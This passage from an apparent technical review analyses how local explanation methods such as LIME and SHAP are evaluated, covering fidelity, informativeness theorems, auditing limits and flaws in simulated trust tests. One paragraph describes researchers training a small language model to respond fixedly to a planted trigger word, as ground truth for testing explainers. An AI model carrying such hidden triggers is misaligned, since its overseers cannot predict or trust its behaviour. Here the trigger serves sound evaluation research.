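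The gains were large for some smooth models. On the Compas data about criminal defendants, s-LIME raised the average R² for a logistic regression from 0.42 to 1.00, and on the Cifar10 images it raised R² for the network Alexnet from 0.55 to 0.84. For VGG16, an image network tested on handwritten digits, R² was about the same with s-LIME (0.56) as with LIME (0.57). Gaudel and colleagues chose each method's σ to maximize R² on the test data, so a user who must choose σ in advance may do worse. For a deep network that classified time series, the best σ varied across three inputs (0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02).

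s-LIME doesn't help with every model. It has no version for text because a word can't be partly deleted. A forest's output is constant within each box and jumps at the edges, so its partial derivatives are zero almost everywhere, and s-LIME correctly returns zeros when σ is small enough. This applies to the wine forest that the paper uses to introduce the problem. For such models, a user has to choose a wider neighbourhood and accept that the weights describe averages over it.

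### Higher fidelity and its price

Newer methods either use a nonlinear surrogate or sample from a more useful region. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) takes the first approach with HF-LIME, which draws samples from a ball around the input and fits a sum of hinge functions to them. A hinge such as max(0, income − 50,000) is zero up to an income of 50,000 and rises in a straight line after that, so a sum of several hinges can follow a curve. Products of hinges can represent interactions between features, such as the one between "not" and "good".

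One experiment compared HF-LIME with LIME and with LEMON, which uses the same kind of ball as HF-LIME but keeps a linear surrogate, across five datasets, three types of model and six kernel widths. Error was the root mean squared difference between surrogate and model on 50,000 new samples. On average, HF-LIME's error was 64.8% lower than LIME's, and LEMON's was 47% lower. Most of the improvement therefore came from sampling nearby, which doesn't make the explanation harder to read. HF-LIME's hinges reduced error by a further 32% relative to LEMON.

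| Data and model | Kernel width | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, random forest | 0.1 | 0.072 | 0.036 | 0.009 |
| Credit, random forest | 0.75√d | 0.320 | 0.145 | 0.090 |
| Wine, neural network | 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| Breast cancer, neural network | 0.75√d | 0.985 | 0.228 | 0.287 |

The last two rows contradict the paper's statement that HF-LIME always had the lowest error. The final row also casts doubt on the comparison with LIME. When the model's output is a probability, a surrogate that always output 0.5 would have an error of at most 0.5, so LIME's surrogate, with an error of 0.985, was useless in the region tested. That region was the ball from which HF-LIME draws its samples, whereas LIME had fitted its surrogate to samples from a much wider area. The comparison with LEMON is fairer because LEMON samples from the same ball as HF-LIME.

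In exchange, the reader loses the single weight per feature, because a feature may have several hinges with different thresholds, and some may involve a second feature. Shrestha and colleagues say that this is about as interpretable as a linear model, but they didn't test it on anyone. To get a simple list again, they combine the coefficients of all the hinges that involve a feature. If combining means adding, the list can mislead even when the surrogate has low error. For example, the surrogate 2·max(0, x − 3) − 2·max(0, 3 − x) is the straight line 2(x − 3), but its coefficients, 2 and −2, add up to zero. The feature would then appear irrelevant in the list, although the surrogate rises steadily with it.

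In *ABLE*, Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025) keep the surrogate simple but fit it to the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. They argue that an input far from this boundary may have only neighbours of its own class, which give little information about what would change the prediction. ABLE therefore starts from noisy copies of the input and searches for a small change to each that flips the predicted class. A second search moves the changed copy just back across the boundary. Each copy yields a pair of points on opposite sides of the boundary, and ABLE fits a logistic regression to all the pairs.

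Khadka and colleagues compared ABLE with LIME and three of its variants on six datasets, using three neural network designs for each. ABLE had the highest fidelity in 16 of the 18 combinations and the best stability in 12. They ran four versions of ABLE with different search methods, which gave it more chances to come first.

ABLE's explanation is still one weight per feature, but producing it is more complicated. ABLE has to run two searches for every copy of the input, and some of the search methods use the network's gradients, which a person with access only to inputs and outputs doesn't have. The weights also mean something different, because they describe the nearest stretch of boundary, which may be far from the applicant in question. That suits a rejected applicant who wants to know what separates her from approval, but not a doctor who wants to know why a patient's risk score is 0.9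 and not 0.8.

### What an explanation lets us rule out

Suppose that an explanation is exactly right about the model at one input. It may still tell us nothing about what the model does anywhere else. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, turn this worry into a definition. They begin with a class F of models that the recipient considers possible, such as all decision trees of depth three. The prediction at the input x₀ narrows F down to the models that agree with it, and the explanation narrows it further:

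F_predict = the models g in F with g(x₀) = f(x₀)

F_explain = the models in F_predict for which the same explanation is valid

We draw *n* random inputs and list, for each set, every combination of outputs its models could give on them. The explanation is informative if, with positive probability, it rules out some of these combinations, so that F_explain allows fewer than F_predict, and uninformative otherwise. The statement "the model's output here is 0.7" is perfectly faithful but always uninformative, since the recipient already had the prediction.

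When a model is known to be linear, an explanation that gives all its slopes, together with one output, determines it completely. This no longer holds if the model can have even a tiny ripple. The function x − 0.001·sin(5000x) never differs from the straight line x by more than 0.001, but its slope at zero is −4. An explanation that reported that slope would be correct, but it would give the wrong direction for any change large enough to matter. If the recipient can't rule out such ripples, they can't use the slope at one point to predict how the model behaves at other points.

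The main theorems extend this contrast to richer classes and to four kinds of explanation. One of these, the counterfactual explanation, is an input that the model would classify differently. The theorems assume tabular data whose probability density is positive throughout the input space.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (the slopes at x₀) | any differentiable function, even with bounded slopes; any polynomial | a function with bounded slopes that change at a limited rate; a polynomial of bounded degree and coefficients |
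| SHAP | a tree of any depth; a sum of one-feature trees of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor (an if-then rule) with some exceptions | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | | a tree, even of unlimited depth |
| Counterfactual, not necessarily the closest | a tree of any depth; any continuous function | a tree of limited depth; a function that changes at a limited rate, if the recipient also gets the counterfactual's score |
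| Closest possible counterfactual | | a tree of any depth; any continuous function |

The closest counterfactual, in the last row, is informative for such broad classes because every input closer to x₀ must have the same label as x₀. Günther and colleagues add that practical programs use rules of thumb to search for it and can't guarantee that they have found it.

The result for SHAP is more surprising because SHAP averages over inputs far from x₀. But its values at x₀ depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with x₀. When the features are continuous, a random new input almost never shares one. A deep enough tree can therefore produce the required SHAP values by adjusting its outputs in very thin slices through x₀, and behave in any way on the new inputs. This holds even for sums of one-feature functions, where SHAP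 recovers each feature's contribution at x₀ exactly, because a function that can jump may give an income of $41,300 a completely different contribution from an income of $41,250.

The uninformative cases in the table stay uninformative for any finite number of explained inputs, as long as the regions covered by the anchors don't overlap.

The theorems apply to LIME less clearly than the paper suggests. The paper groups LIME with the gradient methods, but LIME's default weights for tabular data are averages over the whole training range, so they can't be calculated from the slopes at one point. The negative conclusion probably still holds, because LIME's weights depend on only a few averages. A sufficiently flexible model could change its outputs at any finite set of inputs and offset those changes at other inputs, leaving the averages the same.

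How much this matters in practice depends on two features of the definition. First, it counts only what the recipient can rule out with certainty. Someone who considers violent ripples possible but very unlikely would reasonably learn something from a slope, but Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic conclusions to future work. Second, it classifies an explanation as informative or not, without measuring how informative it is. Every actual decision tree has a finite depth, so by the theorem, an explanation would be informative to a recipient who was told the depth. This may matter little in practice, because the proof for SHAP relies on samples large enough to use up all the tree's leaves. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight leaves, while one of depth 20 can have more than a million. The theorem shows that such a recipient learns something from the explanation of a deep tree, but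 not how much.

A linear explanation should come with a statement about how smooth or simple the model is. Without that statement, a rejected applicant who reads that her debt ratio counted against her cannot be sure that a slightly lower ratio would have helped.

### Checking fidelity from outside

A recipient who can't derive guarantees from one explanation might hope to check it against other people's cases. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) study an auditor who collects the decisions and explanations that a company has given to a random group of applicants, but can't query the model. They define an explanation as a region around the input and a simple classifier that should match the model there. The local loss is the share of real cases in the region on which the classifier and the model disagree. The auditor wants to estimate how many applicants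 received explanations with a local loss above a chosen threshold.

An auditor can check the accuracy of a region's explanation only against other applicants in that region. If the region contains 1% of all applicants, a sample of 1,000 will include about ten of them. If it contains one in a million, the sample will probably include nobody except the person who received the explanation. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call the share of applicants in the smallest region the locality, λ, and prove that the amount of data needed grows roughly as 1/λ. One theorem gives an auditing procedure that succeeds with about that much data. Another shows that any auditor with much less data will, for some combination of model and explanations, produce a wrong estimate at least a third of the time.

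A smaller region makes it easier for a linear explanation to be accurate but harder for anyone else to confirm that it is. Data on three concentric spheres illustrate this conflict when the model puts the middle sphere in one class and the inner and outer spheres in the other. Any linear explanation that uses a ball around a point on the outer sphere must either be wrong for at least a sixth of the cases in the ball or cover at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where *d* is the number of features. That coverage limit is a third of the data with two features, about one case in 20,000 with ten, and less than one in a billion with 20.

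The lower bound describes the worst case. An auditor would fail on some models and explanations, but real ones may be easier to audit. The proof uses if-then rules over boxes, not linear explanations, and the spheres are a constructed example. The paper argues that explanations of images also cover tiny regions, but it doesn't measure them. An outside auditor would have an even more basic problem with LIME, because its output doesn't include a region. A company could exploit all this to mislead applicants, who would have little chance of detecting an invented explanation.

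The result depends most on the auditor being unable to choose the inputs. Someone who can query the model can generate as many samples inside the region as they like. With a thousand random samples, they could estimate how often the explanation and the model disagree on such samples to within about three percentage points, however small the region. LIME needs this kind of access to produce an explanation, so the company that runs it can always check its fidelity. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that applicants who pool their decisions can't check the explanations of complex models with many features, and that a third party with more access to the model would have to do so for them.

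## First test: recovering the features a transparent model uses

An auditor who can read a model's formula can check directly whether an explanation lists the features the model used, rather than judging the explanation by how well it fits the outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues did this in the first of their three simulations, and they reused much of the setup in the other two.

The classifiers labelled reviews of books and DVDs as positive or negative. Each of the two sets had 2,000 reviews, 1,600 for training and 400 for testing. Four of the classifiers used a bag of words, which records the words in a review but not their order. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a word is present. Logistic regression adds up one weight per word and converts the total into a probability. A nearest-neighbour classifier uses the labels of similar training reviews, and a support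 vector machine separates the two classes with a boundary, here a curved one. The fifth classifier, a random forest of 1,000 trees, used only the average of a review's word embeddings, so nobody could inspect it to see which words it relied on.

Ribeiro and colleagues compared LIME with three other methods. The Parzen method approximates the whole classifier with a smooth function and lists the words for which that function is steepest at the review being explained. Greedy deletion removes the word that contributes most to the predicted class, then the next, until the predicted class changes. The third method picks words at random. All four methods could list at most ten words (K = 10). LIME drew 15,000 samples per explanation, three times the software's current default. Ribeiro and colleagues tuned LIME and Parzen by cross-validation, which means testing settings on held-back parts of the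 data.

### Recall of the gold features

The first test used only logistic regression and decision trees, because both are transparent. Ribeiro and colleagues trained them so that neither used more than ten features for any review. The features a model used for a review are that review's gold features. The score is recall, the share of gold features that the explanation lists, averaged over the test reviews. LIME's recall was above 90% for both classifiers and both kinds of review. Parzen's was low overall, which they attributed to the difficulty of imitating a classifier with so many features. Greedy deletion did about as well as Parzen on logistic regression and much worse on decision trees.

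Greedy deletion can fail on trees because deleting one word often changes nothing. Suppose a tree first checks whether a review contains "superb" and predicts "positive" if it does. Otherwise, the tree checks for "moving" and predicts "positive" if that word is present and "negative" if it isn't. If a review contains both words, deleting any single word leaves the prediction positive, so no word seems to contribute. Greedy deletion then has no basis for its first choice and may use all ten deletions on irrelevant words.

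LIME deletes many words at a time, so some of its samples contain neither "superb" nor "moving". If the four combinations of the two words count equally, the tree's output averages 1 when "superb" is present and 0.5 when it is absent. LIME would then give "superb" a weight of 0.5, and it would give "moving" the same weight.

Greedy deletion was also at a disadvantage because it stops once the predicted class changes. Its list can therefore be shorter than ten words, and a shorter list is less likely to include every gold feature.

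### What recall leaves out

In this test, a program compares two lists of words, and no user, real or simulated, makes a decision based on an explanation. The result is therefore evidence only about faithfulness, although Ribeiro and colleagues count the test among their simulated user experiments.

Recall also doesn't fall when an explanation lists words the model doesn't use. If a model uses three words and the explanation lists those three along with seven others, recall is 100%, but precision, the share of listed words that are gold, is only 30%. Recall is the same whether the seven extra words have large weights or weights so small that a reader would ignore them. It is also the same if the explanation gives a gold word the wrong sign.

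The test is easier on shorter reviews. Ten words picked at random contain, on average, 10% of the gold features in a review with 100 distinct words and half of them in a review with 20. Every method was limited to ten words, so LIME's lead over Parzen is better evidence than the 90% figure alone.

For trees, it isn't obvious which features should count as gold. The usual choice is the features that the tree tests on the way to its prediction. For the review with "superb" and "moving", that means "superb" alone, because the tree reaches its prediction before its second test. A tree that tests "moving" first and "superb" second gives the same output for every text, but its gold feature for this review is "moving". An explainer with access only to inputs and outputs cannot tell the two trees apart. LIME gets full recall on both because its list has room for both words. If the list had room for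 only one, LIME would have to miss the gold feature for one of the trees.

### A replication and a harder version

Maas, a student interning at the consulting firm Accenture, later reran the test in *How do you explain that?* (2020). He added SHAP to the comparison, dropped greedy deletion and random choice, and included a third set of reviews, of kitchen products. His most important finding was that reviews had few gold features, on average two to three for logistic regression and about 1.5 for trees. Ribeiro and colleagues had raised the penalty on the logistic regression until no review had more than ten. The review with the most gold features determines how high the penalty must go, so a typical review ended up with far fewer than ten.

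Even with perfect recall, a ten-word explanation could then have a precision of at most 20% to 30% for logistic regression and about 15% for trees. Maas rightly notes that precision would be an unfair score when the explainer has to name ten features, but LIME's recall of more than 90% came from a test in which it could name three or more words for every word the model used.

Maas pointed out that the 2016 paper describes a logistic regression with an L2 penalty (on squared weights), whereas the code for this test used an L1 penalty (on absolute weights), which sets most weights to zero. The instructions for the original code, *lime experiments*, list an L1 model for the recall test and a separate logistic regression for the trust test, which supports this part of his account. The paper calls the first model "sparse", so the discrepancy is probably loose wording in the paper. The instructions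 also include the kitchen reviews, for which the paper reports no results. In Maas's rerun, Parzen beat LIME on those reviews for logistic regression. The instructions don't give the number of gold features per review, so those averages come only from Maas's run.

With the original settings, SHAP recovered every gold feature of the logistic regression on all three sets of reviews. LIME came second on the book and DVD reviews. On decision trees, LIME was clearly ahead and SHAP came second.

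Maas then made the test harder by lowering the penalty, which raised the average number of gold features per review to 9.5 for books, 9.8 for DVDs and 7.1 for kitchen products. Some reviews had more than 50, and for those he counted only the ten most important. Recall fell for every method on logistic regression, and SHAP no longer had a perfect score, but the order of the methods didn't change. He didn't change the trees, because a tree grown to use more words per review would not resemble one built in practice. The harder test therefore doesn't answer the objection for trees.

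Maas also tested whether the explainers put the important features first. He used normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a score from research on search engines. A gold feature in position *i* earns 1/log₂(i + 1), which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third. NDCG divides the total by what a perfect list would earn. Suppose there are three gold features, and the explanation ranks them first, third and seventh. Recall is 100%, but the score for the top three places is 1.5/2.13, or about 0.70. Maas averaged such scores over the positions and multiplied the average by recall to penalize short lists. Features outside the gold set lower the score only if they rank above gold features, which is a sensible way to treat the seven extra words.

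On the harder version of logistic regression, SHAP scored 90% or more for ranking, while LIME and Parzen fell below 80%. On trees, LIME had the best score, 73%. Many reviews in the tree test probably had a single gold feature, in which case the score depends only on whether the explainer put the right word first. LIME usually listed the word the tree had used, but a reader who looked only at the top of the list would have missed it fairly often.

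When a tree used several words, Maas ranked them by their importance in the whole tree because he had no measure of their importance for a single review. He acknowledges this weakness. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) avoids it by using logistic regression and naive Bayes, whose formulas give an exact importance score for each feature of each input. It then compares these scores with the weights from LIME and SHAP.

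Maas's synthetic data give little support to his suggestion that SHAP did worse on trees because it assumes that features are independent, while trees can use them in combination. He generated tables with 50 features, ten of them informative, and in some tables another 15 that combined the informative ones. If dependence between features were the problem, these redundant features should have hurt SHAP most. But with redundancy and a lot of noise, SHAP's recall on trees was slightly higher than LIME's, and on logistic regression SHAP overtook LIME in ranking once the redundant features were present.

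Such small differences in ranking may not mean much. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that rerunning LIME on the same input changed its ranking more than changing how the data represented numbers did. A fair comparison of rankings therefore needs several runs per input.

Recall and NDCG both need a known answer. Maas hoped to find a score that didn't, and tried a metric called "faithfulness" that Arya and colleagues had proposed in 2019. It replaces each listed feature in turn with a background value, records the model's new probability, and computes

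φ = −ρ(weights, probabilities)

where ρ is the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. If removing the features with large weights lowers the probability most, φ is close to 1.

The metric can't score an explanation with one feature, and with two it gives 1 or −1 almost regardless of quality. Longer lists also caused problems, because an explainer that has to name ten features gives tiny weights to words that don't matter, and correlation ignores how small the weights and the changes in probability are. Suppose three listed words have weights of 0.002, 0.001 and 0.001. If removing them gives probabilities of 0.900, 0.901 and 0.901, φ is 1, the best possible score. If each probability shifts by 0.001, to 0.901, 0.900 and 0.900, φ is −1, the worst possible score.

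Maas saw this happen with LIME. Many of its individual scores were close to 1 or −1, and its averages fell between −14% and 12%, whereas SHAP's averages were all above 75%. SHAP scored far higher even on trees, where LIME had recovered more of the gold features. Maas judged the metric unfit for use in its current form, but he thought a repaired version could be valuable because it takes the weights into account.

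### From transparent models to opaque ones

Apart from sampling noise, LIME gives the same explanation for a logistic regression as for a neural network that computes the same function. Success on transparent models therefore carries over to opaque models that behave like them. The models in the 2016 test behaved very simply because only a few words in each review could affect the output, whereas a forest that uses averaged embeddings can respond to every word.

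*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tests explainers on neural networks with hand-set weights, chosen so that each network computes a known formula exactly. One formula is a plain weighted sum. In another, one feature can cancel the effect of a second, as when a normal temperature is no longer reassuring because the patient has just taken a drug against fever. In a third, the weight of one feature depends on another, as when salary counts differently for young and old applicants. The paper also tests explainers on ordinary networks trained on data from the same formulas. The table gives the mean squared error of the explanations against the known answers, with the hand-set network before the slash and the trained one after it.

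| Explainer | Weighted sum | Cancelling features | Interacting features |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, linear regression | 0.000 / 0.001 | 0.179 / 0.253 | 0.099 / 0.104 |
| LIME, Lasso | 0.005 / 0.006 | 0.092 / 0.113 | 0.090 / 0.093 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 / 0.002 | 0.470 / 0.574 | 0.128 / 0.131 |
| Shapley values by sampling | 0.000 / 0.001 | 0.055 / 0.068 | 0.073 / 0.074 |

LIME's results changed little when a trained network replaced one with a known formula, except with cancelling features, where the trained network had not learned the formula very well. They changed much more when the features affected one another instead of being combined in a weighted sum. KernelSHAP and the sampling method both estimate Shapley values, so the large gap between them on cancelling features is probably due to the quality of the estimates rather than Shapley values themselves.

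An older comparison had similar results. *LEAFAGE* (Adhikari, Tax and colleagues, 2018) measured how well LIME's surrogates ranked nearby test cases by the model's score, on a scale where 50 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect. For three kinds of linear classifier, LIME scored at least 99.5 on every dataset. For single decision trees, which are transparent, it scored between 85 and 99 on real data and 59.5 on artificial data with two heavily overlapping classes. For random forests, which are opaque, it scored at least 99 on all the real data and 61.4 on the artificial data. The forests were thus easier to explain than the trees in most cases, perhaps because averaging many trees smooths out their individual jumps. However, these scores measure local fidelity, so they don't show whether LIME found the right features.

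Testing whether an explanation recovers the features a trained model uses requires knowing what the model learned, which may differ from the equation that generated its data. In *Data Representing Ground-Truth Explanations to Evaluate XAI Methods*, Amiri, Weber and colleagues generated loan applications and travel records from equations, trained neural networks on them, and checked whether LIME ranked the features correctly. They explained only correct predictions, but a network can predict correctly without having learned the equation. They also took the correct ranking from a regression of the kind LIME uses, fitted to the generated data, which assumes that such a regression gives the right answer. Their results are also hard to interpret. LIME averaged 0.179 for getting all three loan features in order. If that is a fraction of cases, it is close to the one in six expected from random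 ordering, but another average in the same table is 2.88, which is too large to be a fraction of cases.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, derive the correct importance values from the trained model itself. They use artificial pictures of birds with six parts, such as a beak and wings. The importance of a part is the model's output for the whole bird minus its output for the bird without that part. The training data include birds with missing parts, which removes the common objection that deletion tests give the model unfamiliar inputs. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the method from colour pictures to silhouettes, time series and tables, tested nine explainers and found "significant limitations". Their ranking of the explainers should be treated with some caution, because on the silhouettes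 LIME had 1,500 samples per explanation and KernelSHAP had 25.

Their definition of importance is also one that reasonable people could dispute. In the "not good" example, it would give "good" an importance of −0.3, so LIME and SHAP would be marked down for giving the word a weight of +0.05. For the tree that accepts either "superb" or "moving", removing one part at a time would give both words an importance of zero. When features interact, a benchmark with a known answer tests whether an explainer uses the benchmark designers' definition of importance as well as whether it is accurate.

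This problem disappears if a single feature fully determines the output. Lee and colleagues trained the small language model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. An explanation of that response should give the trigger all the credit. In the version of the model that responded most reliably, LIME gave the trigger 37% of the credit and KernelSHAP gave it 14%, while deleting one word at a time gave it 100%. Single deletions work here because no other word can replace the trigger, whereas in the 2016 decision trees another word often could. In a less reliable version of the model, no method gave the trigger more than 8%, and LIME gave it 2%.

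When a model is already in use and researchers can't plant a trigger in it, they can edit its input and check whether an explanation picks up the edit. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) did this for features inside a language model, using 100 pairs of texts that differed by a small edit. The score was the chance that SHAP ranked a feature affected by the edit above a randomly chosen one, so guessing would score 0.5. SHAP scored 0.79 for insertions and 0.52 for removals.

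## Second test: deciding whether to trust one prediction

An explanation can list the right words and still leave a reader unsure whether to act on the prediction. Testing whether explanations help with that decision requires someone to make it many times and researchers to know when it was right. In *Simulated User Studies for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Plumb and colleagues recommend using simulated users in addition to the two usual kinds of test, which are studies with real users and scores such as local fidelity. Studies with real users take a long time to organize and are hard to get right. Scores are quick to compute but often have little to do with how people will use an explanation.

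### The parts of a simulated user

This kind of test requires choosing what the simulated user is shown, what it already knows, how it decides, and which answers count as correct. In the flu example, a simulated doctor would receive the prediction and the list of symptoms, and might also know that the clinic records headaches carelessly. It could then ignore the headache and check whether the remaining evidence still supports flu. The correct answer comes from the trust oracle, a rule that determines in advance whether the prediction deserves trust.

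Ribeiro and colleagues made these choices for the book and DVD reviews from their first test. They used the same four explainers and limited each explanation to ten words.

| Part | LIME and Parzen | Greedy deletion and random choice |
|---|---|---|
| What the user sees | words with weights | words without weights |
| What the user knows | which 25% of all features are untrustworthy | the same |
| Decision rule | subtract the weights of the marked words, and mistrust the prediction if the class changes | mistrust the prediction if any listed word is marked |
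| Trust oracle | delete all marked words from the review, rerun the black-box model, and label the prediction untrustworthy if the class changes | the same |

They randomly chose features to label as untrustworthy and assumed that users would recognize them. These features stand for things like newsgroup message headers or leaked data, which is information that helps a model in testing but won't be available in actual use.

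The oracle and the user of LIME both reason by removing words. The oracle removes them from the review and runs the black-box model on what remains. The user has only the surrogate, so it subtracts the words' weights from the surrogate's sum.

Suppose that LIME explains a positive prediction for a book review with a constant of 0.40 and three words:

0.40 + 0.08 ("wonderful") + 0.15 ("isbn") − 0.05 ("boring") = 0.58

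The total is above 0.5, so the surrogate also predicts "positive". If "isbn" is marked, the user subtracts 0.15 and gets 0.43. This changes the predicted class, so the user does not trust the prediction.

The model's output without the marked words determines whether the user was right to reject the prediction. Suppose the review also contains "hardcover" and "chapter", which are marked but not in the explanation. The oracle deletes all three marked words. If the model's output falls to 0.46, the prediction was untrustworthy and the user was right. If it falls only to 0.52, the prediction was trustworthy and the user was wrong to reject it.

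In his 2016 blog post *LIME*, Ribeiro does the same arithmetic for a newsgroup message that a random forest assigned to "atheism". Subtracting the explanation's weights for "Host" and "NNTP" gives a probability of 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31. He reports that the forest's output was close to this when he removed the two words from the message. The trust test checks, over many reviews, how often subtracting the weights and removing the words lead to the same verdict.

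The score is F1. Precision is the share of trusted predictions that deserved trust, and recall is the share of predictions deserving trust that the user trusted. The table gives averages over 100 runs, in percent.

| Data and model | LIME | Parzen | Greedy | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books, logistic regression | 96.6 | 84.0 | 53.7 | 14.6 |
| Books, nearest neighbours | 94.5 | 87.6 | 47.4 | 14.8 |
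| Books, random forest | 96.2 | 94.3 | 45.0 | 14.7 |
| Books, support vector machine | 96.7 | 92.3 | 53.3 | 14.7 |
| DVDs, logistic regression | 96.6 | 87.0 | 52.4 | 14.2 |
| DVDs, nearest neighbours | 91.8 | 81.7 | 58.1 | 14.3 |
| DVDs, random forest | 96.1 | 94.2 | 46.6 | 14.5 |
| DVDs, support vector machine | 95.6 | 87.3 | 55.1 | 14.4 |

LIME came first in every row, and Ribeiro and colleagues found all the results significant at the 1% level. In the first version of their paper, they add that reviews of electronics and kitchen products gave similar results. They conclude that LIME helps people assess whether to trust individual predictions. The results support part of that conclusion, but some of the differences in the table come from the design of the test.

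### When one marked word is enough

With greedy deletion or random choice, the user must reject a prediction if any listed word is marked. The probability that none of ten randomly chosen words is marked is 0.75¹⁰, or about 5.6%, so a user given random words rejects about 94% of predictions regardless of how the model made them.

LIME would have fared just as badly under this rule. The marks are random, so ten different words escape them 5.6% of the time no matter how carefully an explainer chose them. Let *p* be the share of predictions that deserve trust. A user who trusts 5.6% of predictions, and is right every time, has an F1 of

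2 × 0.056 / (0.056 + p)

which is only 14% if *p* is 0.75, and lower if *p* is higher. The gap of about 80 points between LIME and random choice thus says almost nothing about which words LIME picks. (Random choice actually did slightly better than it should have. If its decisions were unrelated to the oracle's, its F1 could not exceed 10.7%. Perhaps some of its lists had fewer than ten different words.)

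Greedy deletion did better than random choice, probably because its lists are often short. A list of two words contains no marked word 56% of the time, and a list of four 32% of the time. When greedy deletion lists two or more words, removing the most influential word didn't change the predicted class, and removing any other single word wouldn't have changed it either. The user doesn't take this into account and rejects the prediction even if only one word on the list is marked.

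Ribeiro and colleagues say they used the harsher rule because these two methods don't indicate how much each word contributes. That fairly describes a reader who has only a list of words and no weights to subtract. But it means the comparison tests whether weights are useful, and any method with roughly sensible weights would have passed. Greedy deletion could also have supplied weights by reporting how far each removal lowered the probability. Parzen is the only competitor in the table that had the same rule as LIME, and LIME leads it by between 1.9 and 12.6 points.

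*GraphLIME* (2020) adapts LIME to graph neural networks, which classify items in a network using the items they are linked to. It repeats the trust test with the same rule on two networks of scientific papers, with 30% of the features marked and explanations of 10 to 25 features. The users of GraphLIME and LIME discount marked features with the help of a linear model. The users of greedy deletion, random choice and GNNExplainer, an earlier method for graph neural networks, reject a prediction if they see even one marked feature.

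| Explainer | Lowest and highest F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| GraphLIME | 91.2 to 96.2 |
| LIME | 70.3 to 91.3 |
| GNNExplainer | 61.7 to 79.5 |
| Greedy | 51.4 to 72.9 |
| Random | 14.6 to 40.4 |

The last row is hard to believe. With 30% of features marked, the probability that none of 25 randomly chosen features is marked is 0.013%, yet random choice scored 36.0% with lists of that length on one of the networks. That score is possible only if fewer than one prediction in a thousand deserved trust. Either the lists were much shorter than the paper states or the program used a different rule. GNNExplainer's scores have the same problem, so GraphLIME's lead over LIME is the only comparison worth much.

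### A user who trusts everything

Parzen scored above 94% for both random forests, which sounds impressive until we ask what a user could score without any explanation. A user who trusts every prediction has a recall of 1 and a precision of *p*, so

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

| Share of trustworthy predictions, *p* | F1 for trusting everything |
|---|---|
| 50% | 66.7% |
| 75% | 85.7% |
| 85% | 91.9% |
| 90% | 94.7% |
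| 95% | 97.4% |

LIME's scores range from 91.8% to 96.7%. A user who trusted every prediction would match the lowest score if *p* were 85% and the highest if *p* were 94%. We need to know *p* to judge the table, but neither the 2016 paper nor its first version reports it. (The paper's "p=0.01" is the significance level.) We can't infer it from the random row either, because the F1 of a user who trusts so few predictions barely depends on *p*.

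A later rerun of the experiment allows an estimate. Maas used the same reviews, again marked 25% of the features, and published precision and recall separately. If a user trusts a share *t* of all predictions, then the predictions that are both trusted and trustworthy make up precision × *t* of the total, and also recall × *p*. Since *t* can't be more than 1,

p ≤ precision / recall

For decision trees on DVD reviews, Parzen's user had a recall of 100% and a precision of 84.6%. So *p* was at most 84.6%, and trusting every prediction would have given an F1 of at most 91.7%. Parzen's F1 was also 91.7%, and its user may well have trusted every prediction.

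F1 understates the differences between explainers here. The last column below is calculated from Maas's figures, assuming *p* was exactly 84.6%. If *p* was lower, all three explainers did better than the column shows.

| Explainer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Untrustworthy predictions that the user trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 96.5% | 98.9% | 97.7% | 20% |
| SHAP | 93.6% | 96.2% | 94.8% | 36% |
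| Parzen | 84.6% | 100% | 91.7% | 100% |

A user who never catches a bad prediction can thus have an F1 of 91.7%. LIME's user did well to catch about four in five, but the F1 scores don't show this. The 2016 table has no results for trees, although the instructions for the original code, *lime experiments*, list trees as an option for this test.

For the models in the table, the evidence for LIME is weaker. Parzen's precision is a rough upper limit on *p* if its user did no worse than chance. On that assumption, LIME beat blind trust on Maas's book reviews by at least 4.9 points for trees, 1.5 points for logistic regression, the support vector machine and the random forest, and 0.4 points for nearest neighbours. The true leads are larger if Parzen's user did better than chance.

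Because *p* is the same for every explainer applied to a given model, omitting it doesn't change their ranking, and LIME still scores higher than Parzen. But a doctor or moderator deciding whether to use explanations at all will want to compare LIME with having no explanation, and the 2016 table doesn't include that comparison.

### Deletion on both sides

When the oracle removes the marked words, a typical review loses about a quarter of its distinct words. LIME fits its surrogate to this kind of text. Mardaoui and Garreau's formula gives such a text a weight of 0.87 in the fit at the software's current default width. The trust test therefore checks whether the surrogate and the model fall on the same side of 0.5 for one more perturbed sample. That is close to a test of local fidelity, which Amparore and colleagues warned may favour LIME.

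Parzen's weights are slopes at the original review, so they describe the effect of small changes. Deleting a word is a large change, so the test's design puts Parzen at a disadvantage. SHAP should have an advantage similar to LIME's because it also works by removing features.

The best defence of the oracle is that the words it deletes will often be absent when the classifier is used. Ordinary web pages have no newsgroup headers, so someone worried about a classifier's reliance on them would be right to ask what it predicts without them. The oracle also doesn't use LIME's output to decide what is trustworthy. LIME's user sees only ten words, while the oracle deletes every marked word, including many weak ones that could together change the prediction, so LIME could have failed this test. Its high scores show that ten weights were usually enough to predict the effect of the deletion.

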